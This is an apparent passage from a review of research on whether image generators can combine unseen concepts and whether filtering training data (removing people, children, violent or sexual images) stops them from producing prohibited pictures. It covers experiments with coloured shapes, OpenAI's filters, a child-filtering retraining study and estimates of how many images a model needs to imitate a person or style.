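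A model can fail to draw a new combination even when every concept in it appears in the training set. Okawa and colleagues trained another model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so every small object it saw was a blue triangle. When they requested small circles, red or blue, the model drew small triangles.

In the successful experiment, the training set included large red circles and small red circles, which differ only in size, so the model could learn what the size code did on its own. In the failed one, the small shapes always differed from the large ones in shape or colour too. That model drew small triangles in place of small circles, and further training didn't fix the problem. It kept making the same error after training on additional images of large blue triangles, and training on images of small circles made it lose some of what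 it had learned about colour and shape.

### What a failed request shows

A model that draws a red triangle when asked for a blue one may be unable to draw blue triangles, or it may have the ability but not use it in response to that request. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model can have an ability that ordinary requests fail to trigger. They treated each concept, such as colour or size, as an axis and followed a model's outputs through this space during training. The path sometimes turned sharply. At those turns, the researchers could make the model change a concept by intervening in its internal representations, although ordinary requests for the same change still failed.

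Park and colleagues worked with toy data, and they hypothesize that other generative models also have such hidden abilities. If they are right, failed requests are weaker evidence about what a model can do than successful ones. One correct blue triangle shows that a model can draw blue triangles, but the model may already have that ability at a stage of training when an ordinary user's requests fail a thousand times.

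Whether a model can draw unseen combinations also depends on how it is trained. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a model trained on 10,000 images of coloured shapes until it was 99% accurate on unseen combinations. Developers often withhold the label from some training images so that they can strengthen the label's influence later, but in this experiment this severely harmed the model's ability to combine concepts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) extends the test by Okawa and colleagues to four types of generator, and to faces and synthetic video as well as shapes. It stresses the importance of a continuous training objective, which measures error on a sliding scale instead of having the model choose from a fixed list of image codes. So even if one model can't draw a missing combination, another model trained on the same images might be able to.

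### Unseen pairs and values out of range

With only two values for each property, an experimenter can't test what happens beyond the range of the training data. Sethi and colleagues built a set of experiments called the Visual Generative Lab, with more values and several kinds of request. In one experiment, the model controlled the position and size of an object. The training values were five sizes, with radii from 6 to 14 pixels, and 20 positions, which make 100 pairs. The model trained on about 75 of these pairs. Sethi and colleagues then requested the remaining pairs, along with larger objects and positions further to the right than any in training. These are the average results over six training runs:

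| Request | Position correct | Size correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair, both values seen in training | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Size out of range | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| Position out of range | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Both out of range | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The models averaged 99.9% accuracy on pairs from the training set, so new pairings of familiar values barely reduced their accuracy. Requesting a position seven pixels beyond the training range made nearly every picture wrong. Size accuracy also fell, although all the requested sizes were familiar. In a model that controlled four properties, an out-of-range position reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32% but left colour accuracy at 100%.

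Sethi and colleagues also trained models to control one property at a time:

| Property | Training values | Values between them | Values out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100.0% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | 100.0% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 100.0% | not applicable | 52.5% |

Average accuracy for values outside the training range depends on how far outside it the researchers tested. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels usually succeeded up to 24 pixels and always failed from 27, where the circles began to look square. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on radii of 9 to 16 pixels instead, it succeeded from 5 to 18, so the limit came from the training data and not from the size of the canvas. For position, accuracy was 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training area and 11% at 5.8 pixels. The models often drew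 these distant circles closer to the training area than requested.

The models extrapolated slightly. A program that always returned the nearest training value would have scored 7.1% on size and 0% on position. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Of ten models trained to rotate an arrow, four were accurate at every new angle, while three failed badly at the angles furthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to the results on any of the four properties. A model with about 14 times as many parameters did better on position and number of objects, but not on size or rotation.

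These tests concern properties with a natural scale. They don't show whether a model could generate a shape or colour missing from its training set, because the training sets included every shape and colour tested.

### How many pairings a model needs to see

Coverage, the share of all possible combinations that appears in the training set, had a large effect on most pairs of properties. The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs when Sethi and colleagues included about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible pairs in training:

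| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | 94.5% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Colour and number | Colour | 79.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| | Number | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| | Shape | 34.4% | 82.5% | 93.7% |
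| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| | Number | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

In these experiments, higher coverage also meant more images, which could have explained the improvement. Sethi and colleagues therefore trained other colour-and-shape models with the total number of images fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. Accuracy on unseen pairs still rose with coverage, even though higher coverage now meant fewer examples of each training pair. Adding more images of the same pairs gave no consistent benefit. A few red squares give a model much more evidence that redness and roundness can occur separately than a thousand extra red circles do.

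The number of colours paired with each shape also seemed to matter. In further experiments with about 15,000 images each, Sethi and colleagues used four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours. When each shape appeared in an average of two colours during training, the models got both shape and colour right in about 40% of the unseen pairs. With four colours per shape, they got 59% to 100% right, and with six or more, always 100%. Twelve settings are too few to separate the effect of colours per shape from that of the total number of pairs. Which pairs were missing seemed to matter less. With half the pairs in training, four of five random selections gave 100% and the other gave 87.5%.

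Removing one prohibited combination from a training set leaves coverage very high. If a developer deletes every blue triangle from a set with four shapes and eight colours, 31 of the 32 pairs (97%) remain. Triangles still appear in seven other colours, and blue on three other shapes. In these experiments, that is close to the best possible training data for teaching a model to draw a blue triangle.

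Shape and number was the only pair for which higher coverage improved neither property. At 75% coverage, only 10.0% of the pictures had the right shapes and 46.4% had the right number of objects. In 79% of the pictures, objects merged into a single blob that matched no shape. The training images placed objects in a row only two or three pixels apart, so a small error was enough to join them. There were also only twelve combinations of shape and number in the training range, so even high coverage gave a model few pairings to train on.

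Some of the other failures were much milder. For combinations of size and shape, two-thirds of the size errors were triangles drawn about 8% too large. Sethi and colleagues counted these as wrong, which is reasonable in a test of precise control. But these errors don't suggest that a model would be unable to produce a prohibited kind of picture, because the model still drew triangles.

### Several objects in one scene

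All the successes so far involve a single object or a row of similar ones. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, argue that single-object experiments can be unusually easy, because colours and sizes often vary continuously and the training images therefore cover many more combinations than the class labels suggest. They created Mosaic, a collection of computer-rendered scenes for three tasks:

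- *Colour attribution:* draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
- *Spatial relations:* place one sphere in one of ten directions from another.
- *Counting:* draw between one and ten spheres.

They first included every concept in training and varied how common each one was. In the uneven training sets, the most common class made up about 23% of the images and the rarest 3%. This imbalance made little difference, and accuracy on colour attribution and spatial relations stayed above 90% in training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 images. The result doesn't conflict with the thresholds that Okawa and colleagues found, because even the rarest class in the smallest uneven set had 60 images.

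Counting behaved differently. With 2,000 images, the models were almost perfectly accurate, but nearly all their outputs were close copies of training images. With 10,000 and 50,000 images, there were too many to memorise and accuracy fell sharply, but it recovered at 100,000. At 10,000 images, a model always drew one sphere correctly but drew ten correctly only 44% of the time. Longer training made the models less accurate because they started to draw too few spheres, even though their error on the noise-removal task continued to fall and the pictures remained sharp.

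Much of the difficulty came from the number of objects in the scene. When Jeong and colleagues added objects to the other two tasks, accuracy at 10,000 images dropped there too, though less than for counting. Counting improved greatly when they restricted each object to its own part of the picture, so that the models didn't also have to work out where to put it. In a version with cars on textured backgrounds, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 images, and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000.

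To test unseen combinations, Jeong and colleagues arranged each task as a ten-by-ten grid, with one property on each axis. The colour attribution task already had two properties, the colour of the sphere and the colour of the cube. They added colour as a second property to the other tasks, so a request might be for seven green spheres. They removed 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 pairs from training, along diagonals of the grid so that every value lost the same number of pairs. With 80 pairs removed, each colour still appeared in training with two values of the other property. The total number of images stayed about the same.

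As Jeong and colleagues removed more pairs from the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs fell in all three tasks and at every dataset size. Larger training sets helped but didn't prevent the decline. Accuracy fell least for colour attribution, more for counting, and most for spatial relations. In colour attribution and spatial relations, the models stayed accurate on the pairs that remained in training, so they had learned the concepts but could not always recombine them.

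The errors also differed between tasks. With half the pairs removed, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and typically drew one sphere too many or too few. These near misses suggest that the models had partly learned the concepts separately. For spatial relations, the wrong positions showed no clear pattern.

Longer training did not produce the missing pairs, although it had produced the small blue triangles in Okawa and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy levelled off for both seen and unseen pairs. Jeong and colleagues also replaced the part of the model that processes the request with one trained separately to keep the concepts distinct. This helped the convolutional models only slightly, which suggests that the main obstacle was in the image-generating network.

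### From shapes to photographs

Okawa and colleagues found some direct evidence that their results with shapes extend to real pictures when they repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The models again tended to learn unseen combinations at distance 1 before those at distance 2. They learned one unseen combination even before the training classes, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the photographs. The models did not reach full accuracy on every combination in the time available. Okawa and colleagues consider the shapes useful for finding mechanisms, as mice and fruit flies are in biology, but not a basis for definite conclusions about large generators.

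Jeong and colleagues tested more realistic scenes with two objects from a list of ten, including a dog, a couch, a bicycle and a laptop. The objects could overlap, and the distance to the camera varied. Accuracy on pairs that had never appeared together fell rapidly as the researchers removed more pairs from training. The model often drew only one of the two objects, or drew the wrong second object. The researchers also continued training a released version of Stable Diffusion on more natural images. It got better at spatial relations but worse at counting, much as in the simple scenes.

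Most of these experiments give the model numbers or codes, and using text instead can change the results. When Sethi and colleagues described an object's size in a sentence, using a ready-made text encoder, accuracy on sizes between the training values fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and accuracy on sizes outside the training range fell to zero. But a similar encoder improved Jeong and colleagues' results on unseen combinations, although accuracy still declined as they removed more pairs. The results may differ because an ordinary text encoder represents "red" and "blue" as distinct ideas but doesn't place "radius 12" between "radius 11" and "radius 13". Sethi and colleagues also requested simple shapes from eight released generators. None followed the requested size better than chance, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

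Weak counting and poor control of size offer little protection against unwanted combinations. In the experiments, models did best when drawing a single object with a new pairing of familiar properties, where each property had appeared in training with many partners and had sometimes changed while the others stayed the same. A large photograph collection with one combination removed probably meets these conditions. For example, a collection with no children wearing glasses will still contain children with and without hats, and adults with and without glasses. The main doubt is whether a photographic model treats glasses as a property of the face, like the colour of a triangle, or as a second object to put in the right place, which the models in Mosaic did much worse at.

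Removing every child or every pair of glasses from the training data would create a harder problem for the model. In the closest experiment with shapes, a model that never saw anything blue didn't learn to change colour, but adding about ten blue circles to its training data was enough for it to learn. To remove a concept from a collection of photographs, a filter would have to find it in drawings, reflections and the backgrounds of other pictures, which wasn't necessary with the coloured shapes.

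## Removing a concept from photographs and retraining

Experimenters can leave a concept out of a set of coloured shapes by never drawing it, but to remove one from a collection of photographs they have to find and delete every picture that shows it. They then have to train one model on the remaining photographs and another on the full collection to see what the deletion did. Training two image generators from scratch is expensive, and the earliest attempts described here came from a company that was already building them.

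### OpenAI's early filters

*GLIDE* (2021), by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI, presented an early text-to-image diffusion model of the same name. The researchers thought releasing it without safeguards would make convincing disinformation and fake pictures of people much easier to produce, so they released a smaller model instead. They trained the smaller model on a separate collection of several hundred million images, after removing those that showed people, violent objects or either of two hate symbols.

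To build the people filter, the researchers labelled several thousand images by hand and trained a classifier on them. They set it to delete too many images rather than too few, aiming to miss fewer than 1% of those with people in them. An early version missed some people in poor light or partly hidden, and a classifier that used finer image detail fixed the failures they had noticed. They then ran the filter on 1,024 more images and found no people in the ones it kept.

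Finding no misses in 1,024 images is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with misses making up to 0.3% of the collection, or about 900,000 pictures in 300 million. Even so, the filter seems to have worked well. Nichol and colleagues tried requests designed to defeat the filter and never got a recognisable image of a human from the model on its own, although pairing that model with a second one trained on unfiltered data brought back some facial expressions.

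Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing all people from the training data is enough to stop a model from drawing them on request. But a generator that can't draw people is much less useful than an ordinary one. The released model was also worse than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full data at drawing things that nobody had filtered out. It drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully, and it was much worse at unusual combinations such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues think the smaller training set probably explains the poor symbols. The two models learned from different collections, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from removing people. It also can't show whether the model failed to draw people partly because it was weaker in general.

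For DALL·E 2, its next major image generator, OpenAI kept pictures of people and removed violent and sexual images. The filters deleted about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the deleted images didn't break OpenAI's rules. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company accepted many false alarms because a developer can always train a model on more material later, but removing something it has already learned is much harder.

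To test these filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE that differed only in their data. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced almost only men when prompted for a chief executive, whereas the unfiltered version produced men more often than women, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI suggested that the original data might have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased. The captions were consistent with this explanation, since filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

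OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real collection, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, the image got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. This method can't restore the balance if a filter removes every dog, because there are no dog pictures left to give more weight.

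OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women.

### Finding the children in a collection

OpenAI published little about how often its filtered models still produced what the filters were meant to remove. Creţu and colleagues measured this for children, in a study they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They begin with a formal definition of concept filtering. Let D be a training set of images with captions, and let C′ be the set of concepts to remove. If D_C′ contains every pair whose image shows at least one of those concepts, the filtered training set is everything else:

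D \ D_C′

If "child" is the only concept in C′, this would produce a component-clean training set. But the definition assumes that the developer can identify every member of D_C′. Having people review billions of images would be extremely expensive, so developers are likely to use automated detectors.

Testing a detector requires reliably labelled images. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,000, drawn at random from the images with people in CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Two of the researchers labelled every image. They counted an image as showing a child if someone in it appeared more likely than not to be under 18, even if that person was drawn, sculpted or only partly visible. They agreed that 1,675 images showed a child and 8,262 did not, and could not settle the other 63.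 Children therefore appeared in 16.9% of the images they agreed on.

The best detector that Kireev and colleagues tried combined a commercial age estimator with a language model that read the captions. It found 75.3% of the images with children. The age estimator worked from faces, so it had trouble with children who were facing away or partly hidden. Captions often didn't mention the children. One caption described only a whale washed up on a beach, although the photograph also showed a child.

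Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on the same images and on 2,000 that they had labelled from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with visible faces. Some methods estimated age from faces or bodies, and others put a question about the image to a model that can interpret pictures. Others searched the captions for words such as "toddler", using lists of up to 556 terms, or had a language model read them. The table shows the method that found the most children with each kind of information:

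| Collection | Information used | Images with children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| | Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption only | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| | Image only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The combined methods flagged an image if either the image check or the caption check did. This caught more images of children than either check alone, but it also included the false alarms of both. The most sensitive caption search matched its terms even inside longer words, so it flagged every caption containing "celebration" because of the letters "brat".

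Creţu and colleagues filtered both collections with the method that worked best on CC3M. The best method for LAION-Face found 92.4% of the children there, but it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label all 34 million images, so they accepted one that found 87.3%. The filter deleted 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the collection showed children, so roughly three in four of the deleted images didn't show a child.

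Many pictures of children still remained. CC3M had 2,267,817 images available for download, of which about 41.9% showed people, and 16.9% of those showed a child. The filter missed 6.1% of these:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The same calculation for LAION-Face gives about 519,000 images. Children had fallen from about 7% to 0.6% of CC3M, and from about 12% to 2% of LAION-Face. In a collection of two billion images, of which 7% showed children, a filter that found 94% of them would leave about 8.4 million:

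2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.06 = 8,400,000

At a fixed detection rate, the number of missed images grows in proportion to the size of the collection. A developer with a much larger collection therefore needs a much better detector to miss the same number of images.

### Training with and without the filter

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators on the full and filtered versions of each collection. They used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models and, as developers usually do, trained only the denoising network from scratch. The models in each pair had the same initial parameters and training procedure, so any consistent difference between them should come from the filter. Given the same request and starting noise, both models often produced nearly the same picture, with the same pose and background, but the person was older in the picture from the model trained on filtered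 data.

The researchers then requested images of their stand-in concept, a child wearing glasses. Glasses are a separate concept from childhood, and they can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child. This test leaves open how much success with glasses indicates about the prohibited content.

The researchers used human raters because automated detectors had proved unreliable at recognising children. They recruited 1,135 adults through an online platform and showed each of them 12 pictures from a single experiment. At least three people rated each picture, with an average of five. Raters scored how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did), and estimated the child's age. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or more as a success for the person requesting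 the picture.

To turn these ratings into a measure of difficulty, let r be the share of successful ratings, which estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues define the difficulty as the smallest number of attempts, n, for which the probability of at least one success reaches 0.95. If half of all attempts succeed, five are enough, because 1 − 0.5⁵ is about 0.97. When the success rate r is small, n is close to 3/r, so a success rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many attempts.

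By this measure, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts and the filtered LAION-Face model nine. These figures imply that between 22% and 24% of attempts succeeded with the CC3M model, and between 28% and 31% with the LAION-Face model. Filtering adds at most about ten attempts, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works. For CC3M, that would mean an unfiltered model needed about two.

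Filtering did affect individual images. After adjusting for image style and quality, Creţu and colleagues found that it lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. These are large drops on a scale with six points between its ends, but they give little protection when each attempt takes a few seconds. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

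The study also describes how strong a defence would need to be. A developer could choose how long the model should resist a user, such as 20 years, and compare that with the time the required number of attempts would take. At five seconds per picture, a user could make about 126 million attempts in 20 years. For the model to resist someone who made requests continuously for that long, the success rate would have to be about one in 42 million. With the filtered models, more than one in five attempts succeeded.

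Filtering also made the children in the successful pictures look older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one, and at 7.4 and 15.4 for the LAION-Face models. After adjusting for style and quality, the researchers estimated that filtering made the children look 6.5 to 7.9 years older, depending on the collection and the type of request. The change is substantial, but a 15-year-old is still a minor under the U.S. definition of CSAM.

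The study doesn't show why the age rose. The detectors may have missed teenagers more often than small children, so the remaining examples were older. The models may also have filled the gap with what they had learned from adults. The ages of the children in the images that the filter missed would help to separate these explanations, but Creţu and colleagues didn't report them.

Adapting the filtered models after training largely undid the filter's effect. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering gives a little protection to a closed-weight model, whose parameters the company keeps private, and none to an open-weight one.

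### What happened to lawful pictures

Deleting pictures of children also deletes whatever else is in them. Creţu and colleagues first checked whether this lowered image quality, using a standard score that compares generated pictures with real photographs for the same captions. They scored each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on four sets of captions. The filtered model scored significantly worse in only two of the eight comparisons, by about 3% and 5%, both for the CC3M model.

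An average over thousands of captions can hide a large change in a few of them. The researchers therefore requested three lawful subjects that often appear with children, generating 50 pictures of each from every model, and had people rate the results. These were the statistically significant changes:

| Request | Filtered CC3M model | Filtered LAION-Face model |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | None | Much harder to recognise as a playground |
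| Mother | Easier to recognise as an adult woman; 12.5 years older | 8.8 years older; more often a painting or other stylised image |
| Woman | None | More often a painting or other stylised image |

Confidence that a picture showed a playground fell by 2.3 points for the LAION-Face model, about as much as confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues suggest this is because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children. Removing pictures of children would also remove most pictures of playgrounds. In CC3M, 58% of the images contain no people, so there were probably enough pictures of empty playgrounds left for the model to learn from.

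Filtering can change a concept without removing it, as it did with "mother". According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies. The filtered models left out the babies, as intended, but the women also looked older. This is probably because mothers photographed with small children tend to be young, so the filter removed young mothers more often than old ones. The filter for DALL·E 2 had a similar effect on women in general. Creţu and colleagues expect larger collections to make lawful subjects easier to draw again, because more examples would survive filtering, but do not expect them to correct this kind of imbalance.

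Most of the deleted images didn't show a child, so the researchers tested whether these false alarms caused the side effects by training another model on each collection with a more selective filter. On LAION-Face, this filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of the images without children instead of 18.1%, and its detection rate fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%. The mothers were no longer significantly older and the women no longer significantly more stylised, but playgrounds remained much harder to recognise. On CC3M, the more selective filter caused new problems, making playgrounds harder to recognise and more of the mothers stylised. Fewer false alarms therefore helped in some cases, but even a filter with none would delete photographs that show a mother with her baby.

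### Leftover images or a new combination

The models trained on the filtered data could draw children wearing glasses, but this doesn't show that they had combined two concepts in a new way. The filter was meant to remove images of children, but it missed thousands, and some of those children were probably wearing glasses. If one in fifty were, the filtered CC3M set would still have contained about 200 such pictures, and the filtered LAION-Face set more than 10,000. Creţu and colleagues don't report how many there were. The models may have learned the combination from examples, assembled it from separate pictures of children and of glasses, or done both.

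For the same reason, the study doesn't test a component-clean training set. The best affordable detectors failed to produce one, and models trained on the filtered data kept much of their ability to draw children. This counts against the data premise of the data-based safety argument, because a developer who has run a filter like this one can't say that children were absent from training. But the experiment provides little evidence about the model premise, because nobody knows what the same models would have drawn if the filter had caught every child.

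Even a perfect filter would not have changed the data used to train the ready-made text encoder. The researchers separately tested a concept that was wholly absent from training, a cartoon character created after the model.

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, ran a retraining experiment in which finding the unwanted images was easy. They used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, each for one kind of object or animal. They kept 131 classes of dogs and related animals and treated the other 869 as if they were unsafe. They trained generators of two designs on the full collection and on the permitted classes alone, then requested the restricted classes, both by name and by description. For example, they might describe a ladybird as a small red beetle with black spots. An image classifier checked whether the right thing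 appeared:

| Design | Restricted classes drawn, full training set | Restricted classes drawn, permitted classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with attention | 67% | 2% |
| Network built mainly on attention | 56% | 0% |

This suppression is much stronger than Creţu and colleagues found, which suggests that removing nearly every example of an object can suppress it. However, the models trained only on permitted classes drew those classes correctly slightly less often (80%, down from 82%, for one design and 79%, down from 83%, for the other), and their pictures were less varied.

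The result may not carry over to children. A model that has seen almost nothing but dogs has seen little that would help it draw a garbage truck, but a model trained without children would still have seen millions of adults, who have the same body parts and wear the same kinds of glasses. Age is also continuous, like the size of a circle, and the models that Sethi and colleagues trained on circles could usually draw sizes slightly beyond the training range. If age behaves similarly, a model trained only on adults might be able to draw someone a little under 18. Neither retraining study tested this.

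Sundara Rajan and colleagues also propose a way to keep the useful information in restricted images. Their network has separate branches for permitted content, restricted content and properties that both share, such as lighting and colour. The developer trains all the branches and detaches the restricted one before use. Without that branch, both designs drew the restricted classes in 0% of the tests, to the nearest percentage point, and drew permitted classes at least as accurately as the models trained on permitted images alone. Because the training set deliberately includes restricted images, any safety claim has to rest on the network's design and on tests of its outputs. The method works only for concepts the developer identified before training.

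Creţu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. Their stand-in always involves a face and a clothed child, and models may handle CSAM differently, which the researchers can't lawfully check. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child, so the definition of success is partly subjective. Needing a dozen attempts to get an image clearly wouldn't stop anyone, but even a much higher number wouldn't prove that a model was safe, because a different way of asking might succeed sooner.

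Their models were also far smaller in scale than commercial ones. The researchers expect filtering to protect larger models even less, because more pictures of children would get past the filter and the models would generalise better. They point out that the filtered model trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts. But the filter also missed about 13% of the children in that collection, compared with 6% in the other, and every picture in the larger collection contained a face. Size may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

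Finally, they tested filtering on its own, so they didn't measure how much it adds when a company with a closed-weight model also refuses requests and checks pictures before showing them. Outside researchers would find this hard to measure because many companies, Creţu told Koltermann, publicly support child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they have put in place or how well those measures work.

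## How many examples a model needs to learn a concept

A filter for photographs usually misses some of its targets, as the child filters in the retraining study did. The missed images are harmless if there are too few to teach the model the concept, so a developer needs to know how many it takes. If the filter missed none, the developer would need to know what a model can do with a concept absent from its training data. Researchers have studied both problems with harmless concepts, such as famous faces, painting styles and a cartoon character.

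### Estimating a threshold from finished models

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images a model needs to imitate a style or person recognisably. Imitation is broader than memorisation because the picture need not copy a training image. The most direct way to find the threshold for Van Gogh's style would be to train a series of models on the same collection, changing only the number of his paintings in it. The researchers estimated that this could cost about $10 million for a single concept, so they looked for the threshold in existing models.

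A model trained on web images has seen some painters many thousands of times and others hardly at all. Verma and colleagues used these natural differences in place of retraining. They collected 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists, and tested four image generators trained on three public collections. For each model, the method has three steps:

1. Count the training images of each person or style. The researchers searched the captions for the name and then checked the pictures with a classifier, because only about 60% of the images with a name in the caption showed the person or style.
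2. Generate 1,000 pictures of each person or style, and score how closely they resemble the most similar training images.
3. Sort the people or styles by their number of training images, and find the point where the scores jump.

Suppose six painters have 10, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 training images, and their scores are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The first three scores average 0.02 and the last three average 0.30, so the threshold lies between 100 and 300 images. Real scores are much noisier, so the researchers located the threshold with a standard statistical method for detecting changes in an average.

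The estimates for the four models fell in these ranges:

| Concepts | Lowest estimate (images) | Highest estimate (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 371 | 626 |
| Politicians | 284 | 449 |
| Classical artists | 302 | 416 |
| Modern artists | 208 | 412 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the collections. One of the estimates for celebrities, 399 images, came from a model trained on 2.3 billion, so about one image in six million was enough. The threshold also didn't rise in proportion to the size of the collection. For celebrities it was 626 images in the smallest collection, which had 400 million images, and 617 in the largest, which had nearly 15 times as many. The models differed in other ways too, but a threshold that stays in the hundreds is a problem for filters, because they miss more images in larger collections.

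Van Gogh's style appeared in about 213,000 training images. A filter would have to find 99.9% of them to leave fewer than 208, the lowest estimate in the table. A filter that found 94%, the rate achieved by the best child detector in the retraining study, would leave nearly 13,000.

The researchers also checked their thresholds against human judgement. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, 20 above the estimated threshold and 20 below. Their ratings agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. An art expert did the same for 20 styles and agreed 95% of the time. A developer who relied on the threshold would therefore be wrong about roughly one celebrity in six.

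### What the estimates assume

These results show that models tend to imitate people and styles with more than a few hundred training images. A developer needs to show that cutting the number of training images of a particular painter's work below that threshold would stop the model from imitating the painter. Verma and colleagues have to make three assumptions to infer this from the results.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that concepts of the same kind are interchangeable, so that a painter with 100 training images shows what would happen to Van Gogh if he had only 100. The first version of the study tested this by comparing people or artists whose training image counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in score was close to zero in all four sets. But some of these averages are negative, which means that positive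 and negative differences can cancel out, so the average could be near zero even if individual painters differed greatly.

They also assume that nothing else explains the link between the number of images and the quality of the imitation, which is hard to guarantee with web data. A painter with many pictures online probably also has many followers who paint in a similar way, and a model could learn part of the style from the followers' pictures.

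Jeong and colleagues found a case where this kind of pattern was misleading. Stable Diffusion 3 tends to be better at drawing a given number of objects when that number is common in web captions. In the Mosaic experiments, however, scene complexity mattered more than how common each number was. Large numbers of objects are rarer in captions but also harder to draw, so the pattern doesn't show that the model fails at them because it saw too few examples.

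The third assumption, that every image of a concept teaches the model equally well, conflicts with some of the study's own results. One celebrity appeared in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly. Politicians had lower thresholds than celebrities in every model, and among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many images as celebrities did. A few hundred clear portraits may therefore teach a model more than a thousand group photographs.

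Another source of error is missing images that are labeled with a different version of a person's name. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 training images, but her imitation score was 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers then found another 12,177 images with her first name spelled "Thandie". Most of the other people whom the models imitated surprisingly well also had a second name. A developer who tried to remove her pictures by searching for the first spelling would have missed almost 99% of them, and might have concluded that the model could imitate her without having seen any images of her.

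### Why there is no safe number

The estimated threshold for classical artists in one model rose from 112 images in the 2024 version to 304 in the 2025 version. Both versions used the same model and training data, so the change must come from the analysis. The earlier version compared the generated pictures with all of an artist's training images, while the later one uses only the ten most similar. The later version also averages the estimate over 1,000 random selections of artists. The estimate varied considerably across these selections, and the reported result is 304 plus or minus 56.

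Verma and colleagues also tested their method by training a finished model further on concepts it had never seen. The model needed about 250 images to imitate them. The researchers compare this with an estimate of 234 for the same model, but that figure comes from the 2024 version, and the revised estimates for that group are between 284 and 302. The agreement is still fairly good, although further training may not work the same way as training from the start.

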